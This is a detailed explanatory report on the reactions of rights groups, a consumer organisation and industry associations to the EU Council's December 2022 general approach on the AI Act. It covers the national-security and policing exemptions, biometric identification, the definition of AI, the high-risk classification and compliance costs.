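# Civil-society and industry reactions to the Council's general approach on the EU AI Act (December 2022)

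## What did the Council agree in December 2022, and who responded?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. On 6 December 2022, ministers from the 27 member states adopted a common negotiating position on the draft, known as a general approach. Rights groups, a consumer organisation and several industry associations published responses before, on and after that day. Broadly, the rights groups objected to how much freedom governments had left their own police and security services. Industry liked the law's narrower scope but disliked its new rules for general-purpose AI.

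### How the text came about

The European Commission writes the first draft of an EU law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, in which every national government has a seat, then have to agree on the final wording. Each works out its own version, and their negotiators then meet with the Commission in talks known as trilogues. The law passes if Parliament and the Council both approve the negotiated text.

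A general approach is the Council's version of a law, adopted before trilogue talks begin. It changes nobody's legal duties, but it matters politically because it is the mandate for the Council's negotiators, who can concede a point only if enough governments agree. A clause is therefore easier to remove before the ministers vote than after, which probably explains why much of the lobbying came before 6 December.

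National officials in the Council's working party on telecommunications examined the AI proposal for about a year and a half. The country holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency writes each redraft, or compromise text. The ambassadors' note to ministers, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), describes the sequence. Portugal ran the opening meetings in spring 2021. Slovenia redrafted Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes. France rewrote the rest and presented the first complete compromise text on 17 June 2022. The Czech presidency then produced the second, third and fourth compromise texts, and a final version after the working party met on 25 October and 8 November.

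On 18 November the member states' ambassadors to the EU, meeting in Coreper, unanimously agreed to send that final version to the ministers unchanged. The ministers adopted it on 6 December. Agence Europe's article *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* mistakenly reported the ambassadors' vote as the adoption itself. The wording did not change between the two dates, so a response from late November can fairly be compared with the adopted text.

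Parliament did not adopt its position until June 2023, although its two lead committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of that year. The trilogue ended in a political agreement on 8 December 2023.

### What the ministers agreed

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, from no risk to unacceptable risk (European Civic Forum, *After the trilogues, the EU AI Act falls short of needed guarantees*, 2023). It bans practices in the top tier, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people using data about their behaviour. A system is in the next tier, high risk, if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, policing and migration control. The provider, who develops and markets the system, must meet requirements that cover areas such as data quality, technical documentation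 and human oversight. For a few other systems, the only duty is to be open with people, for instance by telling them that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places no new obligations on the remaining systems.

Almost all of the Act's costs to companies and protections for the public come from its rules for high-risk systems, so industry and civil society both fought hard over which systems count as high-risk. Fines for breaking one of the Act's bans can reach €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, according to a summary by the compliance firm Holistic AI that was shared in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022).

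Four of the Council's changes drew most of the comment:

- Ministers took military, defence and national-security uses out of the Act altogether, in Article 2(3).
- They gave police and migration authorities more latitude, including exceptions from transparency duties and a reworked set of exceptions to the ban on live remote biometric identification (picking people out in public places by their faces or other bodily data).
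- They narrowed the definition of AI to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based methods, and they freed an Annex III system from the high-risk duties if its output is "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to create a significant risk.
- They added a title on general purpose AI, meaning systems with generally applicable functions such as translation or question answering, and left it to the Commission to settle later, in an implementing act (a detailed rule that a committee of member states controls), how the high-risk requirements would apply to them.

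### The Council's case

Ministers unanimously agreed the general approach on the AI Act, according to *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (Council of the EU, 2022). They hoped the law, the first of its kind in the world, would set a standard for other jurisdictions. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, described the result as a "delicate balance" between the uptake of AI and "full respect of the fundamental rights of our citizens".

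The phrase is weak evidence, because the record of the same meeting shows ministers praising a different draft, on digital identity wallets, in nearly identical terms, including "balanced compromise" and "delicate balance". The list of changes is a better guide. For the public, the Council extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies, and widened the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups to cover people vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. Certain public bodies that use high-risk systems would have to register in an EU database, and users of emotion recognition would have to tell people when they are exposed to it. For business, the Council made the data and documentation requirements easier to meet, lowered the caps on fines for small firms, and allowed companies to test systems in real-world conditions without supervision, subject to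 safeguards.

The changes were mixed, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), called the text broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's proposal, citing the narrower definition of AI and the extra filter on high-risk systems.

The unanimous vote also does not show that all 27 governments were satisfied with the text. Germany voted for it but put a reservation in the minutes, which the Council of the EU circulated as *Statement by Germany* (2022). Germany saw "some need for improvements" and referred the other governments to its written comments of 8 November. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, observed that a notable number of member states seemed to accept the text merely "in the spirit of compromise". A general approach needs only a qualified majority, so the presidency did not need all 27 votes.

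### Who responded, and to which draft

Eleven rights groups addressed an open letter to Bartoš and the EU's telecoms ministers before the Council agreed its general approach. It is dated 17 October 2022 in both Amnesty International's copy, *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), and Fair Trials' copy (2022). The number of signatories differs slightly between sources. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* also counts eleven, but Fair Trials listed ten, without Amnesty, and the European Disability Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Act needs to protect human rights* announced twelve and named eleven.

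The groups were working from what they called the "CZ Second text", most likely the draft discussed in September, which was the Czech presidency's second and the third by the Council's own count. AlgorithmWatch (2022), in *The Council's General Approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*, dates the next compromise text to 19 October, two days after the letter. The letter's complaints therefore need checking against the December wording before they are treated as criticisms of what the ministers agreed.

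Half of the letter concerned things the Council had left out. The groups wanted people affected by an AI system to have a right to an explanation and to an effective remedy. They wanted organisations that use high-risk systems to publish an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. They also asked for binding accessibility rules for people with disabilities and a real role for civil society in standard-setting. They got nothing on most of this in December, but there was some progress on complaints. The groups had asked that public-interest organisations be able to lodge them, and Article 63(11) of the adopted text lets any "natural or legal person" with reason to suspect an infringement complain to the supervising authority. That wording covers associations, which are legal persons. But complainants could expect only that the authority would follow its own procedures, which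 falls short of the remedy the groups wanted.

The other half attacked the definition, the purely accessory test, the transparency exemptions for police and migration authorities, and the national-security exclusion, all of which the Council had put in. The groups also complained that the Council had weakened a requirement for national enforcement bodies to employ enough permanent staff who understand fundamental rights.

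Industry groups responded once the ambassadors had settled the text. BSA, which represents business software companies, published *EU AI Act Should Maintain High-Risk Approach to Advance Digital Transformation* (2022) on the day of the ambassadors' vote. It asked EU lawmakers for a clearer definition of high-risk AI and called the inclusion of general purpose AI "more problematic". On 30 November BusinessEurope (2022), the federation of national employers' organisations, commented on what it still called the "potential" general approach. It commended the Council on the definition and on high-risk classification, but said it was "gravely troubled" by the direction of the Act as a whole. It also thought that more could have been done "if time allowed". When introducing *BusinessEurope Statement on Potential AI Act General Approach* (2022), the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic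 said it had asked members of the Czech government, which was running the negotiations, to spend more time on the text.

DIGITALEUROPE, which speaks for the digital industry and its national associations, wrote to member states on 5 December with its eye already on the trilogue. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement* (2022) credits three presidencies with more legal certainty for business and then makes four requests:

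- sandboxes, in which companies can try out systems under a regulator's guidance, including at European level;
- freedom for companies to divide up responsibilities by contract;
- no duplication of the existing rules on machinery and medical devices;
- a single contact point in each country.

Its most striking number is a compliance cost of well over €300,000 for a 50-person firm bringing one AI product to market. The figure comes from a study for the Commission's impact assessment, so it is based on the 2021 proposal and does not account for the lighter documentation the Council had since offered small firms.

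On 6 December, before the ministers had voted, the German digital association Bitkom (2022) welcomed the tighter definition but called the risk classification "too vague". Its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), dated 14 December, redrafts the general-purpose articles in bold and strike-through. No other association in this group responded to the adopted text in that much detail. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, criticised its own government in an article headlined "How the German government decided not to protect people against the risks of AI". One repost dates the article 8 December, but it opens by describing the ministers as meeting "today", which suggests it was written on 6 December.

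On the morning of the ambassadors' vote, the European consumer organisation BEUC warned that they were about to agree on a "weak position", Table.Media reported in *Permanent representatives to vote on AI Act today* (2022). After the ministers' decision, BEUC said that the ministers had not dealt with facial recognition by companies in public places and had weakened the high-risk rules, according to iTnews Asia's *EU position on AI rules draws criticism from lawmaker, consumer group*.

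In EDRi's *Civil society calls for the EU AI act to better protect people* (2022), dated 6 December, 195 organisations and individuals asked for stronger rules on AI in migration control. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, led the letter with Access Now, the Refugee Law Lab and PICUM, a network that works with undocumented migrants. They criticised the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and hoped to influence Parliament, which was then preparing its amendments. The letter is good evidence of what these groups wanted from the Act, but despite its date, it does not show what they thought of the Council's general approach.

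| Author | Date | Addressee | Draft in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven rights groups | 17 October 2022 | Ivan Bartoš and EU telecoms ministers | Czech compromise text, probably that of September |
| BSA | 18 November 2022 | EU lawmakers in general | Final text, on the day of the ambassadors' vote |
| BusinessEurope | 30 November 2022 | The Council | Final text, awaiting the ministers |
| DIGITALEUROPE | 5 December 2022 | Member states | Final text, with the trilogue in mind |
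| Bitkom | 6 December 2022 | Press and public | Final text, just before adoption |
| AlgorithmWatch | 6 December 2022 | The German government | Final text, on the day of adoption |
| BEUC, in iTnews Asia | 6 December 2022 | Press and public | Adopted text |
| EDRi, Access Now and others | 6 December 2022 | The EU, chiefly Parliament | Commission proposal of 2021 |
| Bitkom | 14 December 2022 | Negotiators in the coming trilogue | Adopted text, Articles 4a to 4c |
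| ALLAI | Early 2023 | None named | Adopted text |

Most of the gaps in this list are among rights groups. EDRi and Access Now seem to have issued no separate statement on the adopted text, and Amnesty appears mainly as a signatory or supporter of joint letters. Their views on the Council's position have to be inferred from the October letter, written two drafts before the adopted text, and a later letter. In November 2023, with the trilogue nearly over, all three told member states in EDRi's joint letter, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), that exempting police and migration control from public transparency would make oversight of them "practically impossible".

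The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, summarised the general approach in its December newsletter without judging it. It gave its assessment in July 2023, when *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) compared the Council's text with Parliament's for the trilogue negotiators. By then ChatGPT, released six days before the ministers met, had become the main example in arguments about general-purpose AI.

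## Why did rights groups object to the security and policing exemptions?

Rights groups thought governments were exempting their own police, border and intelligence services from a law meant to restrain dangerous AI. They were largely right about what the Council's wording allowed, although several of the gaps they criticized were already in the Commission's proposal.

### The national-security exclusion

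The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems developed or used "exclusively" for military purposes. The Slovenian presidency then also excluded systems exclusively for national security, according to *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL co-signed the October open letter.

The Council's December 2022 text dropped the word "exclusively" from the exemption. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "if and insofar" as they are marketed or used for activities outside Union law, "and in any event" for military, defence or national-security work. The first exclusion is modest, since the EU cannot regulate where it has no powers. The second goes much further, because it exempts national security even where Union law would otherwise apply. The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers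 private companies doing such work as well as ministries and intelligence agencies. Under a separate paragraph on systems not marketed in the EU, the Act would not apply if a European agency sent images to a contractor abroad and used the results for national security.

Dropping "exclusively" also made the exclusion depend on how a product was used rather than on the product itself. Under the Commission's wording, the Act covered a product with both military and civilian uses, whereas the Council's wording meant the same product could be regulated when a police officer used it but not when an intelligence officer did.

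The groups warned in the open letter, which AlgorithmWatch published in full, that public bodies could use intrusive AI, even for mass surveillance, without special safeguards whenever they invoked national security. They proposed exempting only systems that fall outside the scope of Union law. The December text includes those words, but the phrase "in any event" stops them from limiting the exemption. ECNL's fear that authorities could "recycle" banned systems for national security is also reasonable. Article 2(3) exempts national security uses from the whole Act, including its bans, so an intelligence service could run a social-scoring system for that purpose without breaching the Act.

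ECNL obtained a legal opinion from Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law. *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (Korff, 2022) examines the draft Act alongside a planned AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, and covers military uses, national security and cross-border police cooperation. When presenting the opinion, ECNL said lawmakers wanted to exclude AI from the new rules in the contexts where it arguably threatens fundamental rights most. The issue of police cooperation concerns Article 2(4), which exempts foreign authorities that use AI under law-enforcement agreements with the EU or its members. The Council inherited that clause from the Commission.

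Ministers justified the military and national security exclusions in recital -12a, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. They relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military AI, they added that public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. They also included a safeguard under which an excluded system falls under the Act if someone uses it for another purpose, such as policing.

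The EU Court of Justice has read Article 4(2) more narrowly than the ministers did. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies retain customers' data, the Court held that the national-security exception covers only what the state does by itself. Vogiatzoglou (2024) explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU law applies where a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. Bringing security work under EU law need not prevent it. The Court accepted that a serious threat to national security could justify retaining everyone's data for a limited time, subject to independent review.

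Vogiatzoglou argues that an exclusion covering private entities conflicts with this case law. That may go too far, because the Court was deciding whether national measures could fall outside an existing directive, whereas lawmakers drafting a new regulation can give it a narrower scope. But the ruling does weaken the Council's justification. Ministers made a political choice to exempt private contractors, which Article 4(2) did not require.

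The boundary of national security is also hard to draw. The Court's definition includes preventing terrorism, yet Article 5 of the Council text treats terrorist attacks as a police matter and requires independent authorisation for live face recognition. The same search could need that authorisation or fall outside the Act entirely, depending on which agency runs it and how the government describes it. ECNL doubted that developers could tell in advance whether a system would be used to investigate drugs or respond to a bomb threat. The Court's test does not help them much, because it separates national from public security partly by how serious and immediate a threat is, which a company can hardly know when it puts a product on the market.

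### When an intelligence service lends its software to the police

Suppose a company sells a face-recognition tool to an intelligence service, which uses it to look for foreign agents in live footage from a railway station. Under the Council text, the company would not have to document its training data or show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. The service would not need a judge's permission, because the ban on live identification would not apply to it.

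A year later the service lends the tool to police officers looking for a burglar. Recital -12a brings it back under the Act and makes the police, as its users, responsible for its compliance. They would need a national law permitting live use, an offence with a high enough maximum sentence and an independent authorisation to run it live. They would only have to meet the rules for high-risk systems to search recorded footage. Either way, they would need technical documentation that the company never had to write.

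The safeguard is sensible but difficult to enforce. A recital helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties of its own. The loan might never be discovered, since neither the service nor the police would have to register the tool publicly. If the service found the burglar during its own security work and gave the police only a name, the police would never have used the system.

Under the groups' alternative, the company would probably have been subject to the Act from the start, because selling software is ordinary market activity, even if the intelligence service's own use was exempt. The documentation would then have existed when the police borrowed the tool.

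ECNL's real-world example was Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group built for national security. Governments also used it for law enforcement, and abused it to spy on ministers, journalists and dissidents. Pegasus is not mainly an AI product, but it shows how easily a surveillance tool moves from one purpose to another. Recital -12a addresses the use of such tools in policing, but it does not protect a journalist whose government calls the surveillance a matter of national security.

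### Live face recognition by the police

Article 5(1)(d) of the Council text bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions. Real-time systems compare faces with a database as the camera records them, while "post" systems search footage afterwards. The table compares the Council's version with the Commission's proposal and the final Act.

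| Clause | Commission, 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey the ban | Police | Police and anyone acting for them | Police and anyone acting for them |
| Search for victims | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | Specific potential victims of crime | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people |
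| Threats | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or physical safety; terrorist attacks | "Imminent" dropped; threats to health and critical infrastructure added | "Imminent" restored; health and infrastructure removed; terrorist threat must be genuine |
| Criminal investigations | Suspects and perpetrators of offences on the European arrest warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Any person sought for such an investigation; other specified offences added if the maximum is at least five years | Suspects only; 16 types of offence with a maximum of at least four years |
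| Urgent use without prior approval | Police may ask during or after use | Police must ask during use, without undue delay, and stop if refused | Police must ask within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if refused |

AlgorithmWatch argued on the day of the vote that the draft had so many loopholes that it enabled remote biometric identification rather than prohibiting it. It pointed out that private companies and public authorities other than the police could still use the technology, and that the police could still search recorded footage. This is correct, but those gaps were already in the Commission's proposal, and the Council closed a small one concerning private companies. Its first compromise text, in 2021, had already clarified that other actors might operate such systems for the police, and the December wording brings those contractors under the ban.

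AlgorithmWatch's complaint about wide exceptions is a fairer criticism of the Council. Ministers removed the requirement that a threat be imminent, and added threats to health and infrastructure and a further group of offences. They also replaced "perpetrator or suspect" with "a natural person", which on its face would let police search a crowd for a witness. Recital 19, however, still refers only to perpetrators and suspects, and omits the additional offences. It also says that the Act should not require prior authorisation when officers use databases to identify someone who cannot or will not prove their identity during a check. Recital 9 excludes prisons and border control areas from the definition of a public space.

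The claim that the draft "enabled" the technology is more doubtful. Police could use live identification only in a country that had passed a law allowing it, and under recital 23 the Act itself does not provide a legal basis for processing the data. Without a national law, the ban would have applied. Still, the groups had reason to worry that interior ministries could use the list of approved exceptions as a template for such a law.

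Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act* also reported BEUC's objection that the ban would not cover facial recognition by private companies. A supermarket that compares shoppers' faces with a list of suspected thieves would escape the ban, but it would still be regulated. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies, and the AI Act would treat the system as high-risk. BEUC wanted an outright ban in the Act, which would have been simpler for consumers to rely on than a general prohibition with exceptions.

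### Police secrecy

The Commission had planned a public EU database in which providers would register their high-risk systems. The Council extended registration to public bodies that use these systems, but exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities in Articles 29(5a) and 51(2). Article 51(1) also exempted providers from registering systems they sell for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

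The December text was worse than the draft the groups had complained about in October. That draft allowed the database entries for such systems to omit their intended purpose, but under the December text the systems would not appear in the database at all. A journalist or lawyer could no longer use it to find out that the police had bought a system or what it was for.

The groups also objected that the protection for "sensitive operational data" was so vague that it would become a blanket exemption. Article 29(4) requires users to tell the provider about serious incidents and risks, but lets police withhold such data. Article 47 contains a similar exception for reports to the Commission and other member states about emergency authorisations. Strictly, police must still report the incident itself, but Article 3 does not define "sensitive operational data", so in practice each force could decide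 how much to reveal.

The Council also weakened Article 14(5), which requires at least two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. It exempted police and migration authorities where the check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments could therefore drop the second check in policing, where it matters most because a false match can lead to an arrest.

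CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, later described these changes as exemptions from the requirements for high-risk AI. That is accurate for registration, some reporting and the two-person check, but police systems would still have had to meet the requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Outsiders would have struggled to check whether they did.

### Germany's interior ministry

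AlgorithmWatch held the German interior ministry, then led by the Social Democrat Nancy Faeser, responsible for much of this. Sources in government and parliament told the organisation that the ministry was behind both the weaker limits on biometric identification and the exemptions for police and migration authorities. Yet Germany's governing parties had backed an EU ban on biometric recognition in public spaces in their 2021 coalition agreement, according to Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition*. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum*, an open letter from German groups dated 8 November 2022, urged the government to keep that promise and secure a ban without loopholes.

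The sources are anonymous, so the account needs some caution. The news service Tagesspiegel Background did report that Germany wanted looser rules for policing and migration, but heise online's *AI Regulation* listed the German government among those calling for a general ban on biometric mass surveillance. Both can be true if the government opposed live identification but defended searches of recorded images. site36's *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* gives some support for this, reporting that German police were already comparing pictures of unknown suspects with a federal database holding the faces of 3.6 million people, a practice described as "retrograde" identification. The campaign group Digitalcourage still considered the government's position a broken promise.

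### Migration control

The migration statement of 6 December, written with the Commission's proposal in mind, made four demands:

- ban the most harmful uses, such as AI lie detectors, risk profiling of individuals and forecasts that help authorities stop people from reaching Europe;
- add more border and surveillance technology to the high-risk list;
- apply the Act to the EU's large migration databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints;
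- make the authorities' use of AI transparent and open to oversight.

The Council text did little to meet the signatories' demands. It contains no ban specific to migration, and its registration exemptions go against the fourth demand. The Council also took travel-document verification systems off the high-risk list. The signatories had particular reason to want public oversight because a person refused entry at a border may not know that software influenced the decision, and often has little time or legal help to find out.

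### What became of the exemptions

In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban live remote biometric identification in public spaces without exceptions, a position far from the Council's. In a joint letter that November, EDRi and fourteen other organisations asked governments to accept a full ban and drop the "blanket exemption" for national security. They warned that partial bans would probably "legitimise rather than limit" abusive surveillance.

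The governments kept most of what they wanted on national security. Article 2(3) of the 2024 Act restores the word "exclusively", but the exemption still applies regardless of the type of entity, and recital 24 still lets security services use a civilian product outside the Act. Computer Weekly reported that ECNL counted this exemption among the law's five fundamental flaws. Vogiatzoglou expects it to matter less in practice, because intelligence services depend on commercial suppliers, who may not find it profitable to build a separate, non-compliant version. Data protection law also continues to apply when an agency relies on personal data that private companies collected. Even so, the public would have little insight into how an agency uses a compliant product.

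The final Article 5 restricts live identification more than the Council's text did and, in several respects, more than the Commission's. Police must assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand and may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. "Post" (after-the-fact) identification remains legal, though targeted searches in criminal investigations have a separate authorisation requirement. Amnesty International, which had wanted a full ban, called the political agreement of December 2023 a devastating global precedent.

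The registration dispute ended in a compromise. Article 49 of the final Act puts police and migration systems in a secure, non-public part of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. This gives regulators access that the Council text would have denied them, but journalists and affected people still have none. The Act also defines sensitive operational data as information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, which answers the groups' complaint about vagueness. It keeps the exception to the two-person check.

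The migration groups got less of what they wanted. The high-risk list now includes some systems that identify people at borders, but AI lie detectors are classed as high-risk rather than banned. Systems already running in the EU's migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

The bans took effect in February 2025. In July 2025 police in Frankfurt began using live face recognition near the main railway station, under a Hesse state law, to look for missing people and suspected terrorists, both of which are among the Act's exceptions. Hungary's parliament had gone well beyond those exceptions in March 2025, when it banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by face recognition, although the penalty for attending was only a fine. Live identification for such an offence would breach Article 5. If police instead matched photographs after the march, the ban on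 live identification would not apply, and the Act's rules for searches of recorded images were not due to take effect until August 2026.

National-security uses of AI are harder to track because agencies do not have to report them under the Act. Prabu and Wisniak argue in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026) that European governments are expanding biometric surveillance and algorithmic risk assessment while the exemptions leave much of this unregulated.

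## Why did industry and rights groups disagree over which systems count as high-risk AI?

Under the Council text, software used in a sensitive field such as recruitment could avoid the Act's main duties if it did not meet the definition of AI in Article 3(1) or if, under Article 6(3), its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Industry groups welcomed both changes because they wanted the law to exempt ordinary and low-risk software. Rights groups feared that the changes would also exempt harmful systems. They were largely right about the definition. The accessory test was stricter than they suggested, but it relied on companies to classify their own products honestly.

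### Simple software and the definition of AI

The Commission's proposal counted software as AI if its developers had used any technique on an annexed list, which was broad enough to include ordinary statistics. The Council deleted the annex. Its own definition limited the methods that counted and required a system to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to reach its objectives. BusinessEurope called this "highly positive" because the idea of autonomy brought the definition closer to the OECD's. Bitkom wanted the Act to cover only systems that pose new risks because of characteristics specific to AI.

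The range of techniques shrank less than it seems, since recitals 6a and 6b still mention logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search methods. The more important change is in recital 6, which excludes systems that automatically carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons".

In the October open letter published by AlgorithmWatch, rights groups objected that technically simple systems can do serious harm. They also thought that a law covering only advanced techniques would give organisations a reason to stick with traditional software. They called "autonomy" highly vague, and the December text did little to fix that. Recital 6 explains autonomy as the degree to which a system functions without human involvement, but doesn't specify how much autonomy counts as an "element".

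### SyRI under the adopted wording

The letter's example was SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The groups described it as a spreadsheet and a script for creating risk profiles. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked.

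Whether the Council's definition would have covered SyRI depends on where its rules came from:

- If officials chose the warning signs and wrote the scoring rules themselves, recital 6 points to exclusion.
- If a statistical method learned the weights from past fraud cases, recital 6a points to inclusion.
- If officials encoded their knowledge in an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, recital 6b also points to inclusion.

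The last case is hard to reconcile with the first, because people write the rules in both. Recital 6b even counts "matching" and "sorting" as ways of drawing conclusions, and a script does roughly that when it compares a benefit claim with other records. A ministry that wanted to avoid the Act could still describe such a script as the automatic execution of its own rules. The Commission could have specified the covered methods further in an implementing act, but the letter was right that a system like SyRI might fall outside the Act.

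If SyRI counted as AI, it would be easier to show that it was high-risk, because the Council put systems that help authorities deny, reduce or reclaim benefits in that category. The government might have argued that SyRI was accessory to decisions because it only suggested whom to investigate. But recital 32 says that profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of people from their personal data, should not "typically" count as accessory.

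Courts could still use other laws to stop a system outside the Act, as the Dutch court did with SyRI, but that court acted only after authorities had used the system. The high-risk rules would have required SyRI's developers to test it and examine its data for bias before use. BusinessEurope and Bitkom saw the Act as a law about new technical risks, a view that would exclude spreadsheets. The rights groups wanted protection from harmful automated decisions, because it makes little difference to a person wrongly suspected of fraud whether a civil servant or an algorithm chose the weights.

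### A ranking that the recruiter may ignore

The accessory test matters only for systems that meet the definition and have a use listed in Annex III. For example, an employer with 400 applications for one job might use a tool that ranks the CVs. The tool's provider might argue that its output is accessory because the recruiter can ignore the ranking and open any CV. On the adopted wording, that argument should fail, because Recital 32 allows the exemption for output of "negligible or minor relevance". If the recruiter has time to read only 40 CVs and starts at the top, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 360 people. Scoring candidates on their personal data is also profiling. A tool that only translated the CVs for information or filed them would probably qualify for the exemption, because the recital gives translation and document management as examples.

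A more practical objection in the letter was that providers would have to decide "in abstract" whether customers would use a system in an accessory way. The maker of the ranking tool might sell it to hundreds of employers, some of whom read every CV while others stop after the first page. The maker would have to classify the tool before knowing how employers would use it, and would save money by assuming that they would read every CV. If it classified the tool as exempt, it would not have to register it, because only high-risk systems had to be registered. A regulator might then learn of the tool only through a complaint.

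Exempting a system because a person has the last word is also somewhat circular. Article 14 of the Council text requires high-risk systems to help their human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An exempt ranking tool would not have to meet that requirement, even though its exemption would assume that the recruiter judges independently.

ALLAI complained that the "extra horizontal layer", the test in Article 6(3), watered down the Act, much as BEUC had said of the high-risk rules in general. They were right about the test, because the Commission's proposal treated every system with a listed use as high-risk, and the test could only remove systems from that group. The Council of the EU defended it as a way to spare systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. That is a reasonable aim,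 since without any filter a tool for translating CVs might carry the same duties as one that ranks them. But the letter asked for Article 6(3) to be removed entirely rather than narrowed.

The charge of dilution is less convincing for Annex III. Ministers removed three uses from the list, including crime analytics, and added two: critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance. Insurance was already a concern for BEUC. *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection*, its November 2022 leaflet on the Commission's proposal, gave the example of a Dutch driver who pays more for car insurance because she lives in a deprived neighbourhood. The Council's addition would not have helped her because it did not cover car insurance. BEUC also wanted basic duties of fairness and transparency for all AI, so a longer list alone would not have satisfied it.

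### Industry's complaint about the same test

Industry welcomed the accessory test but still thought too many systems counted as high-risk. BusinessEurope complained that the categories remained broad and overlapped with product-safety law, and it saw no clear method behind Annex III. Bitkom wanted regulators to assess the risk of each specific application instead of classifying whole types of use.

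Much of BusinessEurope's concern was about timing. The Commission was to define "purely accessory" in an implementing act within a year of the law's entry into force, and BusinessEurope feared that companies would hold back investment until then. The Council text would have given companies three years before the duties applied, so they would have had at least two years to prepare if the Commission met its deadline. The concern was still fair, because the Commission might have missed it.

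Both sides wanted legal certainty, but they proposed opposite remedies. The rights groups thought that the accessory test severely compromised legal certainty, and asked for a return to the Commission's original rule, under which a listed use was enough to make a system high-risk. That was the most certain rule available. BusinessEurope wanted an "unequivocal way of identifying high-risk usage" but also "more nuance". These are difficult to combine, because assessing each application, as Bitkom proposed, requires more judgement from companies and regulators.

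Industry also wanted lighter duties for systems that remained high-risk. Polish Confederation Lewiatan asked in its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023) for compliance to depend on technical feasibility and companies' best efforts. The Council had already moved in this direction by requiring training data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

### DIGITALEUROPE's requests

DIGITALEUROPE concentrated on making compliance easier. It wanted one sandbox to test how the law would affect businesses before it applied, and another to help companies comply afterwards. The Council text already provided for national sandboxes, but DIGITALEUROPE wanted a firm commitment from governments and a pan-European version.

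DIGITALEUROPE complained that the Act overlapped with existing EU product-safety law. The Council text makes an AI component of a medical device high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. Medical-device law requires such an assessment even for some medium-risk products, as recital 31 acknowledges, so a manufacturer could face the Act's full duties for a device that that law does not consider high-risk. The Council had partly eased the problem by allowing one set of technical documentation for both laws. Besides the national contact points, DIGITALEUROPE wanted the AI Board, the committee of national representatives, to play a strong coordinating role so that authorities would not apply the Act in 27 different ways.

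It has since got much of this. The 2024 Act requires a single contact point and at least one sandbox in every country, although the deadline for the sandboxes has slipped to August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, lets the Commission's AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. The Omnibus also exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements, but the Commission must write equivalent rules under machinery law. Medical devices remain under both laws, but the Commission can now lift duplicate duties where the sector's own law protects people equally well.

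### The €300,000 compliance bill

DIGITALEUROPE's warning about costs deserves more caution than its other points. Its figure for a 50-person firm is based on a Commission study by the research institute CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They estimated that a firm would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system (its internal procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) and about €71,000 a year maintaining it.

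DIGITALEUROPE did not show its calculation, but the cost of setting up a quality management system probably makes up most of its figure. If so, the figure is for a firm that does not yet have such a system. A firm would also pay most of this cost only once, so a second product would add much less. The Act requires a quality management system only from providers of high-risk systems, but DIGITALEUROPE wrote of "one AI-enabled product", which sounds like any product containing AI.

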